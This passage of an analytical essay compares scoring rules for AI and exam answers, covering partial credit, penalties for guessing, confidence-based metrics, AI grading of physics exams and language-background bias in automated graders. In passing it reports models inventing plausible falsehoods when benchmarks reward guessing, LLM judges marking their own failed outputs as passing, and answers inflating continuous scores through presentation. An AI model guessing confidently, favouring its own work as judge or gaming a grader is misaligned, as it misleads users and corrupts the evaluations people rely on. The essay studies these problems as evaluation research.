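Under convex credit, the model earns 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.75, and the pattern earns 0.25 + 1 + 0.10 + 1 = 2.35. Nguyen and colleagues defend convex credit as a way for an institution to avoid rewarding knowledge it can't rely on, but here the rule gave the higher mark to a pattern that requires no knowledge. This is partly because the answer keys are unbalanced. The sequence true, true, false, false is the right answer to 14.5% of the questions, compared with 6.25% in a balanced key, and a rule with a large bonus for the fourth correct answer rewards anyone who hits a common sequence. Four questions are also a very small sample. Over all the exams, the model's average of 0.884 is far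 above what any fixed pattern could earn.

### What half an answer is worth

A half-right answer should earn half credit when each part is useful on its own. Someone who asks for the phone numbers of four plumbers and gets two correct numbers can still call two plumbers. Proportional credit also suits a test that samples a student's knowledge.

Half an answer can be worth nothing if its parts only work together. A prescription for the right drug at the wrong dose isn't worth half as much as a correct one. A program that crashes on its first line is useless to a customer, even if the rest of the code is good, but it could save another programmer most of a day's work. The credit rule therefore has to fit what the scores are for as well as the subject of the question.

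OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to scoring model outputs, gives an example in which a model must extract a person's name and email address. One grader checks whether the email address is exactly right, another measures how close the name is to the correct one, and the final score is the average of the two. An output with a perfect name and a wrong address scores 0.5, although a message sent to that address won't reach the person. Multiplying the two scores would give zero for any wrong address and still give partial credit for a misspelt name if the address is right. The software lets developers use either formula.

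The guide also recommends scores that rise gradually as answers improve, because they help a model learn which changes matter. That is a reason to give a nearly working program some credit during training, even if a customer would give it none. A developer can use one credit rule for training and a stricter one for reporting results.

A confident false answer can be worse than no answer if someone acts on it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for an elevator, and that overstating the capacity is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study.

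Human examiners face the same choices and settle them by judgment. Slepkov (2013), in *Integrated Testlets and the Immediate Feedback Assessment Technique*, describes two multiple-choice physics exams in which students scratched off a coating to see whether their choice was right, and could try again if it wasn't. A right answer on the second attempt earned 0.5 of full credit on the midterm and 0.3 on the final, and later attempts earned nothing. Slepkov wanted to keep students thinking after a first mistake without letting guessers pass. A pure guesser could expect 30% on the midterm, which had five options per question, and 32.5% on the final, which had four.

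Partial credit seems not to have harmed the measurement. The average correlation between marks on a question and the total mark was 0.41 with partial credit and 0.39 without it. With only about 50 students, that difference is too small to show that partial credit helped, and it is no reason to give a partly right answer 0.5 rather than 0.3.

### Ready-made half marks

Evaluation software often supplies a value for partial credit, so developers don't have to choose one. UK AISI's software scores a partial grade as 0.5 by default, but only if the developer turns on partial credit. A sample prompt in the OpenAI guide assigns 0.5 to answers that are "somewhat similar in meaning" to the reference answer. The same example sets the pass threshold at 0.5, so all these answers pass.

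The default credit for a partly right answer can decide which system ranks first. Suppose system P gets 50% of its answers right and 40% partly right, while system Q gets 65% right and 5% partly right. P scores higher if partly right answers earn half credit, but Q scores higher if they earn none.

| Value of a partial grade | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 66% |
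| 0.5 | 70% | 68% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 69% |

P leads if a partial grade is worth more than about 0.43. Someone who accepted the default value would not have deliberately chosen the resulting ranking. If a report gives the number of right, partly right and wrong answers, readers can apply their own value for a partial grade.

### Omissions and false additions

A credit rule that counts only right parts gives 0.5 to both "Karl Marx" and "Karl Marx and Friedrich Nietzsche". To treat them differently, an examiner can subtract a penalty L for each false part:

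mark = (right parts − L × false parts) / required parts.

| Answer | L = 0 | L = 0.5 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Marx | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Karl Marx and Friedrich Nietzsche | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Karl Marx, Friedrich Engels and Friedrich Nietzsche | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

If the marks are meant to measure knowledge, L should arguably be zero. Neither of the first two answerers named Engels, and the one who wrote "Nietzsche" at least seems to know that Marx had a co-author called Friedrich. But someone who relies on the answer is worse off with the false name, because the answer doesn't show which of the two names to trust.

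In a report on a medical scan, missing a tumour can be worse than inventing one, because a missed tumour may go untreated, while a second scan can rule out an invented one. Some measures are strict about any error. Nguyen and colleagues mention RadSEM, which splits radiology reports into single findings and gives no credit when errors exist.

The penalty also discourages answerers from listing every plausible name. An answerer can sometimes score better by stopping after "Karl Marx", which amounts to saying "I don't know" about the rest.

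### Credit for "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this encourages language models to invent plausible falsehoods. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected mark than "I don't know". Developers choose between models and training methods partly by such marks, so models keep guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that evaluations don't cause the falsehoods directly.

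The remedy they propose is a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. If the answerer has a probability p of being right, the expected mark for answering is

p − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence target t, the examiner sets L / (1 + L) equal to t and solves for L:

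L = t / (1 − t).

The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 version of the paper gives 2 for 0.75, apparently by mistake, and the 2026 version gives 3.) The same formula applies to a single part of an answer. If the penalty L is 1 for each false name, an answerer should add a second author's name only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Suppose an answerer is certain of 60 answers out of 100 and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others.

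| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Total without guessing | Expected total with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 44 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −12 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −180 |

An examiner can get the same incentives without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, t for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. But a system that always says "I don't know" then scores 75% at a target of t = 0.75, which could look impressive on a leaderboard.

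Some exams for people have long penalized wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite several Indian entrance exams, the American Mathematics Competitions and earlier versions of the SAT and GRE. Such penalties are rare in the main AI benchmarks. Of the ten benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has an LLM judge score replies from 1 to 10. An honest "I don't know" may get only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with some invented facts gets 5 or 6. A graded scale can therefore reward guessing as much as a binary one.

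The effect shows up in results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave almost four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it declined to answer more often. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that wrong guesses would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% right against 20.2%.

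They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of early 2026. The model answers twice and replies "I don't know" if the two answers disagree. Without a stated scoring rule, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

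### Do models follow the stated penalty?

The proposal assumes that a model can estimate its chance of being right and compare it with the target. In tests by Kalai and colleagues, the four models generally declined more questions as the target rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing.

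Smaller models hardly respond to the target. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share by only 0.8 percentage points. For up to 40% of the questions, one version made decisions that no consistent use of the target could explain, such as declining a question at a low target and answering it at a higher one.

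In another test, Moon showed the models a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models still largely ignored the target, so poor self-knowledge isn't the whole explanation.

Models may also have a target of their own. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%. Moon cites another result in which GPT-4o, given a target of only 10%, still declined 47% of the questions.

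A developer can instead ask the model how confident it is in each answer and discard answers whose confidence is below the target. Moon found that this clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a target of 0.5. But at a target of 0.75, it did worse than the instruction when the confidence estimates had been calibrated on one set of questions and used on another.

These findings weaken the proposal as a quick fix, but they don't justify binary marking. A model that ignores a stated penalty for wrong answers will score badly, and a benchmark should show that. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence target when they ask a chatbot a question, and that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. Their scheme has no category for the answer "Karl Marx" unless the examiner applies it to each name separately.

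### Scoring the answerer's confidence

A single penalty also suits only one kind of user. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) makes this point about training, where a fixed penalty teaches a model one balance between answering and declining. An alternative is to have the model state its confidence with every answer and then average its score over all possible targets. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, if all targets count equally, the result is

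score = v − (p − v)²,

where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the stated confidence. The second term is the squared error behind the Brier score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also trains models on a mixture of correctness and the Brier score.

*ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea for evaluation. ECUAS stands for the expected cost of an uncertainty-augmented system, which gives an uncertainty u along with each answer. In the simplest case, accepting a wrong answer costs the user 1, accepting a right one costs nothing, and rejecting any answer costs γ. The user accepts an answer if u is no greater than γ. Because γ differs between users, the metric averages the cost over all values of γ, and a setting n determines each value's weight.

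For questions with unlimited possible answers, the loss with n = 1 is u² for a right answer and 1 + (1 − u)² for a wrong one. If confidence is p = 1 − u, this loss equals 1 minus the training score above. With n = 0, the loss is u for a right answer and u − ln u for a wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Right, n = 1 | Wrong, n = 1 | Right, n = 0 | Wrong, n = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
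| 50% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| 99% | 0.00 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 4.62 |

Lower values of the metric are better. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences, because that setting penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. As n grows, the metric approaches a simple count of errors.

ECUAS is designed to replace the area under the risk–coverage curve, a widely used measure that depends only on the order of the uncertainties. A system that claims 99% confidence in all its right answers and 98% in all its wrong ones does as well as possible on that measure, although a user could hardly act on those figures. ECUAS penalizes the system heavily for the wrong answers.

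Stated confidence can't replace partial credit. An answerer who is sure that Marx was one of the authors, and knows that the second name is missing, can't express this by claiming 50% confidence in "Karl Marx". The general version of ECUAS lets a partly right answer receive a smaller penalty than a wrong one. The uncertainty is then the expected penalty for the answer instead of its probability of being wrong. But Estienne and colleagues leave the penalties to the user, who has to decide how much to penalize half an answer before calculating the metric.

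## Do graded scores treat answerers more fairly?

Students might call a score unfair in four different senses, and graded scores help with some more than others. A student who writes "Karl Marx" and gets zero might object that half an answer deserves some credit. Others might object that a weaker classmate scored higher, that the grader penalized their English, or that nobody can explain the mark.

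### Four senses of fairness

- The penalty should be in proportion to the fault. Within a single question, only graded scores can achieve this, and only if the middle values reflect how much of the answer is right.
- Better answerers should rank above worse ones. Graded scores can separate two answerers who got the same number of questions fully right, but unreliable middle values can also put the wrong one ahead.
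- Equally good answers should get equal marks, whoever wrote them and in whatever style. A graded scale does nothing by itself to ensure this.
- The rules should be the same for everyone and open to appeal. A mark that adds up separate parts is easier to contest than a single 0.6 from an LLM judge, especially if no rule distinguishes 0.6 from 0.7.

Marking can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Vietnam's convex rule is the same for every student but isn't proportional. The 13-percentile shift that Nguyen and colleagues reported came from comparing marks given under different rules.

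### Partial credit in physics exams

*Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* tested whether an AI grader can give proportionate marks. GPT-5.5 marked handwritten papers from three assessments in India: an olympiad exam with 350 candidates, the final olympiad selection camp with 26, and a university exam in quantum mechanics with 40. It used the examiners' mark schemes without access to their marks. One examiner had given the official marks for each question, and a second had checked them.

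The study reports results from two complete markings of all the papers, Round I (RI) and Round II (RII). After Round I, the researchers examined where the AI's marks differed from the official ones, revised the instructions, and had GPT-5.5 mark the same papers again without seeing its earlier marks. The new instructions told the model to work page by page and identify the evidence for each mark. They also included clearer mark schemes for three questions or question parts, which carried about 3.6% of the available marks.

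| Comparison with the official marks | RI | RII |
|---|---|---|
| Same mark, all 7,058 question parts | 63% | 70% |
| Difference of more than one mark, all parts | 13% | 7% |
| Same mark, parts with official partial credit | 24.6% | 32.8% |
| Average difference where both gave partial credit | 0.92 marks | 0.72 marks |

RII may overstate how well the method would work on a new exam, because the researchers had revised the instructions to fix disagreements on the same papers. They recommend repeating the test on papers not used in the revision.

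GPT-5.5 usually agreed with the examiners on whether an answer deserved no credit, partial credit or full credit. In RII, it gave zero to 80% of the parts the examiners had given zero, partial credit to 86% of those with partial credit, and full marks to 87% of those with full marks. It was least accurate on the exact amount of partial credit, matching the official mark on only about a third of the partial-credit parts.

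Partial credit can be more proportionate than binary marking even when it is imprecise. If an answer deserves 2 marks out of 4, binary marking is off by 2 marks whether the answer gets full marks or zero. But GPT-5.5's errors tended to favour the student. Its marks for written conceptual reasoning were too high by an average of 13.3% of the maximum in RI and 4.3% in RII. When it gave partial credit to work that the examiners had marked zero, it awarded about one mark on average.

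Human examiners may not agree much better on such answers. In one cited experiment, four instructors marked 20 physics answers. On answers of middling quality, the intraclass correlation between the instructors was only 0.28 with a general mark scheme, but 0.89 with a checklist. Nobody independently re-marked the olympiad papers, so it is unclear how often a second examiner would have given the same partial credit.

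These errors did not change who was selected for the final olympiad team. In both rounds, the five students with the highest AI marks also had the five highest official marks, though in a different order. The ranking combined two theory papers and three experimental ones, so errors on individual questions could cancel out.

The marks were less reliable for selection from a single paper. On the earlier olympiad exam, the AI's top 10 included only 3 of the official top 10 in RI and 7 in RII. Its top 40 included 31 of the official top 40 in both rounds. About 35 to 40 candidates normally go on to the final camp, so with 40 places, AI marking would have excluded nine students who qualified under the official marks. On the university exam, RII gave 34 of the 40 students their official grade and the rest a neighbouring one.

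These results support using graded AI marking as a second opinion, as the researchers recommend. They don't show that graded marks led to a fairer team selection than right-or-wrong marks would have, because the study didn't test right-or-wrong marking.

### Rankings that depend on the marker

Changing the grader can reorder a ranking even if every verdict stays binary. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, tested 12 language models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. He first graded their answers with a strict program that compared words and numbers with the reference answer. He then used verdicts from a small LLM judge, Phi-4-mini, for all but the yes-or-no questions.

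| Model | Strict matching | Rank | LLM judge | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% | 1 | 89.7% | 9 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 83.7% | 3 | 88.6% | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 10 | 94.8% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1% | 12 | 92.4% | 7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from 10th to 1st with the same answers when the marking method changed. But this compares strict marking with lenient marking, not binary with graded, because both methods mark each answer as either right or wrong.

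The judge's ranking may not be the fairer one. Pall checked 174 answers on which Phi-4-mini disagreed with a second LLM judge, and agreed with Phi-4-mini on only 43%. Phi-4-mini also rejected 13.5% of the LLaMA-3.3-70B answers that strict matching had accepted, compared with 2.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If many of those rejections were mistakes, they lowered LLaMA's score more than Gemini's. The judge's scores were also closer together, with 7.6 points between the best and worst models instead of 14.5, so a few mistakes could change several places in the ranking.

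*PhysMent* (2026), a test of AI models on physics problems, reports both pass-or-fail and graded results. GPT-5.5 passed 50.0% of the problems and GLM-5 passed 45.2%, a gap of about 5 points. Their average graded scores were 0.583 and 0.351, a gap of about 23 points.

The gap is wider at least partly because the two methods mark different things. If they marked the same things, partial credit could only raise a model's average above its pass rate, but GLM-5's graded average is below its pass rate. *PhysMent* explains that GLM-5 often got the final value right but missed intermediate answers, which counted towards the graded score. Whether the graded score ranks the two models more fairly depends on whether the test should measure those intermediate answers.

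### How a small bias passes through

Suppose a grader likes one style of writing and adds a small amount b to the score of every answer in that style. Let s be the score an answer would get without the bias, and t the threshold for a correct answer. If no score reaches the top of the scale, the average graded score rises by exactly b:

average of (s + b) = average of s + b.

A pass-or-fail verdict changes only if the bias carries an answer across the threshold. The share marked correct therefore rises by

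share of answers with t − b ≤ s < t.

With b = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.70, these are the answers that would have scored at least 0.65 but less than 0.70.

| Answers in that band | Rise in average graded score | Rise in share marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
| 20% | 5 percentage points | 20 percentage points |

Neither scale is fairer in general. The threshold slightly reduces the average effect of the bias when 4% of answers are in the band, but makes it four times as large when 20% are. It leaves the average effect unchanged at 5%, which is the share that would be in the band if scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1. A threshold does the most harm when scores cluster just below it, and it can remove the bias entirely when no scores are close to it.

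The averages also don't show how the benefit is distributed. Graded marking adds 0.05 to every answer in the favoured style. If 4% of those answers are in the band just below the threshold, pass-or-fail marking gives each of them a full extra mark and leaves the other scores unchanged. If the grader marks a style down instead, answers just above the threshold may fail under pass-or-fail marking.

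Graded scores make it easier to find a bias for or against a particular style of answer. A bias of 0.05 shifts the score of every answer in that style, but it changes a pass-or-fail verdict only when the answer is near the threshold. A severity model can correct for the bias only if it has a separate term for that style.

### Language background and writing style

A fair test for bias has to compare answers of the same quality, since two groups' average marks may differ only because one group wrote better answers. Researchers can compare versions of one answer rewritten in different styles, or different answers that human graders gave the same mark.

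Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) took the first approach in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each answer with grammatical errors, in informal language and with non-native phrasing. Two open-weight models marked the answers from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions not to penalize grammar, style or non-standard English. The table shows how many points the essays lost on average.

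| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, most of the losses were close to zero. The largest statistically significant loss was 0.40 points, from Qwen for non-native phrasing in mathematics. All the original answers were correct, so the study provides little evidence about how style affects partial credit in these subjects. A grader may ignore slang in a complete solution but deduct points for it when judging whether a half-finished solution shows understanding.

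The essay results also come from only 20 prompts. The researchers wrote the answers and the variants themselves, and turning the arguments into slang may have weakened some of them. Still, a loss of nearly two points is large enough that, with a pass mark of 7, an informal essay that deserved an 8 would fail, though one that deserved a 10 would still pass.

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, had a language model score 12,100 real essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The essays were by speakers of 11 languages. The model had been trained on other TOEFL essays and used a five-point scale in half-point steps. Human raters had already placed the essays in a low, medium or high band, so Gayed could compare essays within each band.

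In every band, writers from European language backgrounds got higher average scores than those from East Asian ones. The last two columns show how many essays stayed in the band the human raters gave them when Gayed converted the model's scores into bands. The figures for the medium and high bands are calculated from his results for each language.

| Human band | European lead in average score | European essays in the same band | East Asian essays in the same band |
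|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 points | 48% | 66% |
| Medium | 0.33 points | 78% | 90% |
| High | 0.30 points | 79% | 56% |

The score gaps are 4% to 7% of the five-point scale, but the gaps in band agreement are 12 to 23 percentage points. This difference resembles the example with 20% of answers near the threshold. Each band contains only three possible scores, so many essays are half a point from a boundary.

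The model tended to move weak essays by German speakers up a band and strong essays by Japanese speakers down. Overall accuracy would have hidden this pattern. The model agreed with the human band for 76.5% of essays by German speakers and 79.1% of those by Japanese speakers, so it would seem to have treated the Japanese speakers slightly better.

Gayed can't tell how much of the gap is bias, because the bands are broad and European writers in the high band might have been closer to the top of it. He found that the number of training essays from each language didn't explain the pattern. He also cites a study in which another model overrated essays by German speakers more than those by French, Spanish or Chinese speakers.

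Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly compare an average score with a threshold in *BRIDGE the Gap*. They trained a model to mark science answers by California eighth-graders on a scale of 0, 1 and 2. Human raters had given English learners lower marks than other students, and the model widened that gap. The table shows the widening in percentage points, with the average score converted to a share of full marks.

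| Question | Widening in average score | Widening in share with the top mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The threshold made the widening look larger on four questions and smaller on one. The size of this effect depends on where the threshold is. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, the average mark equals the share of students with at least 1 plus the share with 2. The figures therefore imply that almost all the widening on questions 2 to 5 occurred at the top mark, and that a threshold of 1 would have shown little or none. The effects are small and varied considerably when the researchers retrained the model.

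Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to a shortage of high-scoring answers by English learners. These made up less than 1% of the data, so the model learned what a top answer looks like mainly from other students' answers. To fix this, they had GPT-4o rewrite other students' top answers in the style of English learners and added 20 of the rewrites to the training data. This removed most of the widening in both measures on question 5, but the gap in top marks grew slightly on question 4.

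Not every automated marker shows such a bias. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) tested models on essays from a French language exam and found no overall bias by gender, task or test-takers' usual language. Small biases by language and task appeared only among essays on which human raters agreed weakly.

Human raters may also be biased, and a model calibrated to their marks will then tend to reproduce the bias. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of peer review by language models, describes preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate the same scientific content lower when it's written in non-native-like English. The gender differences that Li and colleagues found concern the raters, not the people who wrote the answers.

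When the answerers are AI systems, a model acting as judge may favour its own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had language models judge whether outputs met yes-or-no criteria that a program could check. On a programming test, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right, but it was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed criterion as met in its own output as in an unrelated model's.

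Pombal and colleagues found that judges showed about as much self-preference on an instruction-following test when they applied yes-or-no criteria as when they gave the whole answer one score. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. On the health benchmark HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, which could easily change a ranking.

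Answerers can also try to gain marks through presentation alone. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) found that continuous scores were easier to inflate than binary verdicts, but they counted any rise in a continuous score, however small, as inflation.

### Rules and appeals

Partial credit needs more rules than right-or-wrong marking, because someone has to decide what earns each part of the mark. A 3-mark question in the quantum mechanics exam asked for a diagram and a mathematical description. The original mark scheme gave 1 mark for the diagram and 2 for the description, but left the grader to decide what an incomplete answer deserved. In RI, GPT-5.5 gave one incomplete answer 2 marks, while the official mark was 0.5.

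The researchers then divided the 3 marks among five specific requirements, such as the labels on the axes. In RII, GPT-5.5 gave the same answer 0.5. Across all 40 students' answers to this question, the new scheme raised exact agreement with the official marks from 15% to 45%. A detailed scheme also makes an appeal easier, because a student can point to a labelled axis that the grader missed, whereas under the original scheme they could only argue that the answer deserved more.

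Some exams avoid partial credit within a question and rely on appeals to correct grading mistakes. In *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading*, Grabowski (2026) studied exams in which students work out problems on paper and enter each result as a capital letter in a table. An AI model reads the letters, and a program compares them with the reference answers. Grabowski's main measure of fairness is the false-rejection rate, the share of right answers that the system marks wrong.

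He tested two versions of the system on 61 exams with 3,141 answers. In one, the model received only the page. In the other, it also received the reference answers, which made it more likely to read an unclear letter as the correct one. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model he recommends.

| | Page only | Page and reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| False rejections | 52 (2.17%) | 14 (0.58%) |
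| False acceptances | 1 | 11 |
| Exams with a worse grade | 12 | 3 |
| Exams with a better grade | 0 | 4 |

The reference answers greatly reduced false rejections, but they can also increase false acceptances, which rose from 5 to 80 for GPT-5.2 and from 1 to 193 for Grok 4.3. A system chosen only for its low false-rejection rate could therefore accept many wrong answers.

Grabowski considers false acceptances less serious because they don't take marks away from anyone. This is reasonable in a course that every student can pass, but not in a competition. If only five students can join an olympiad team, an undeserved mark for one student can keep another off the team.

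His appeals process has the same asymmetry. Each student receives the marked exam by email and is asked to reply only if correcting a mistake would improve the grade. This should catch the three exams graded too low, if those students check their results and complain, but not the four graded too high.

Pall's study shows how much one-sided corrections can affect a ranking. He also tried a rule that accepts an answer if either the strict program or the judge accepts it, so the judge could reverse the program's rejections but not its acceptances. Under this rule, DeepSeek-R1-Distill tied for first, compared with last under strict matching and 7th under the judge alone.

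An evaluator can't reliably flag its own mistakes for review either. In RII, GPT-5.5 marked 1,724 question parts from the final selection camp with high confidence and no request for review, but 87 of those marks differed from the official ones by more than a point. When places are limited, examiners therefore need to check some marks that neither the student nor the evaluator has questioned.
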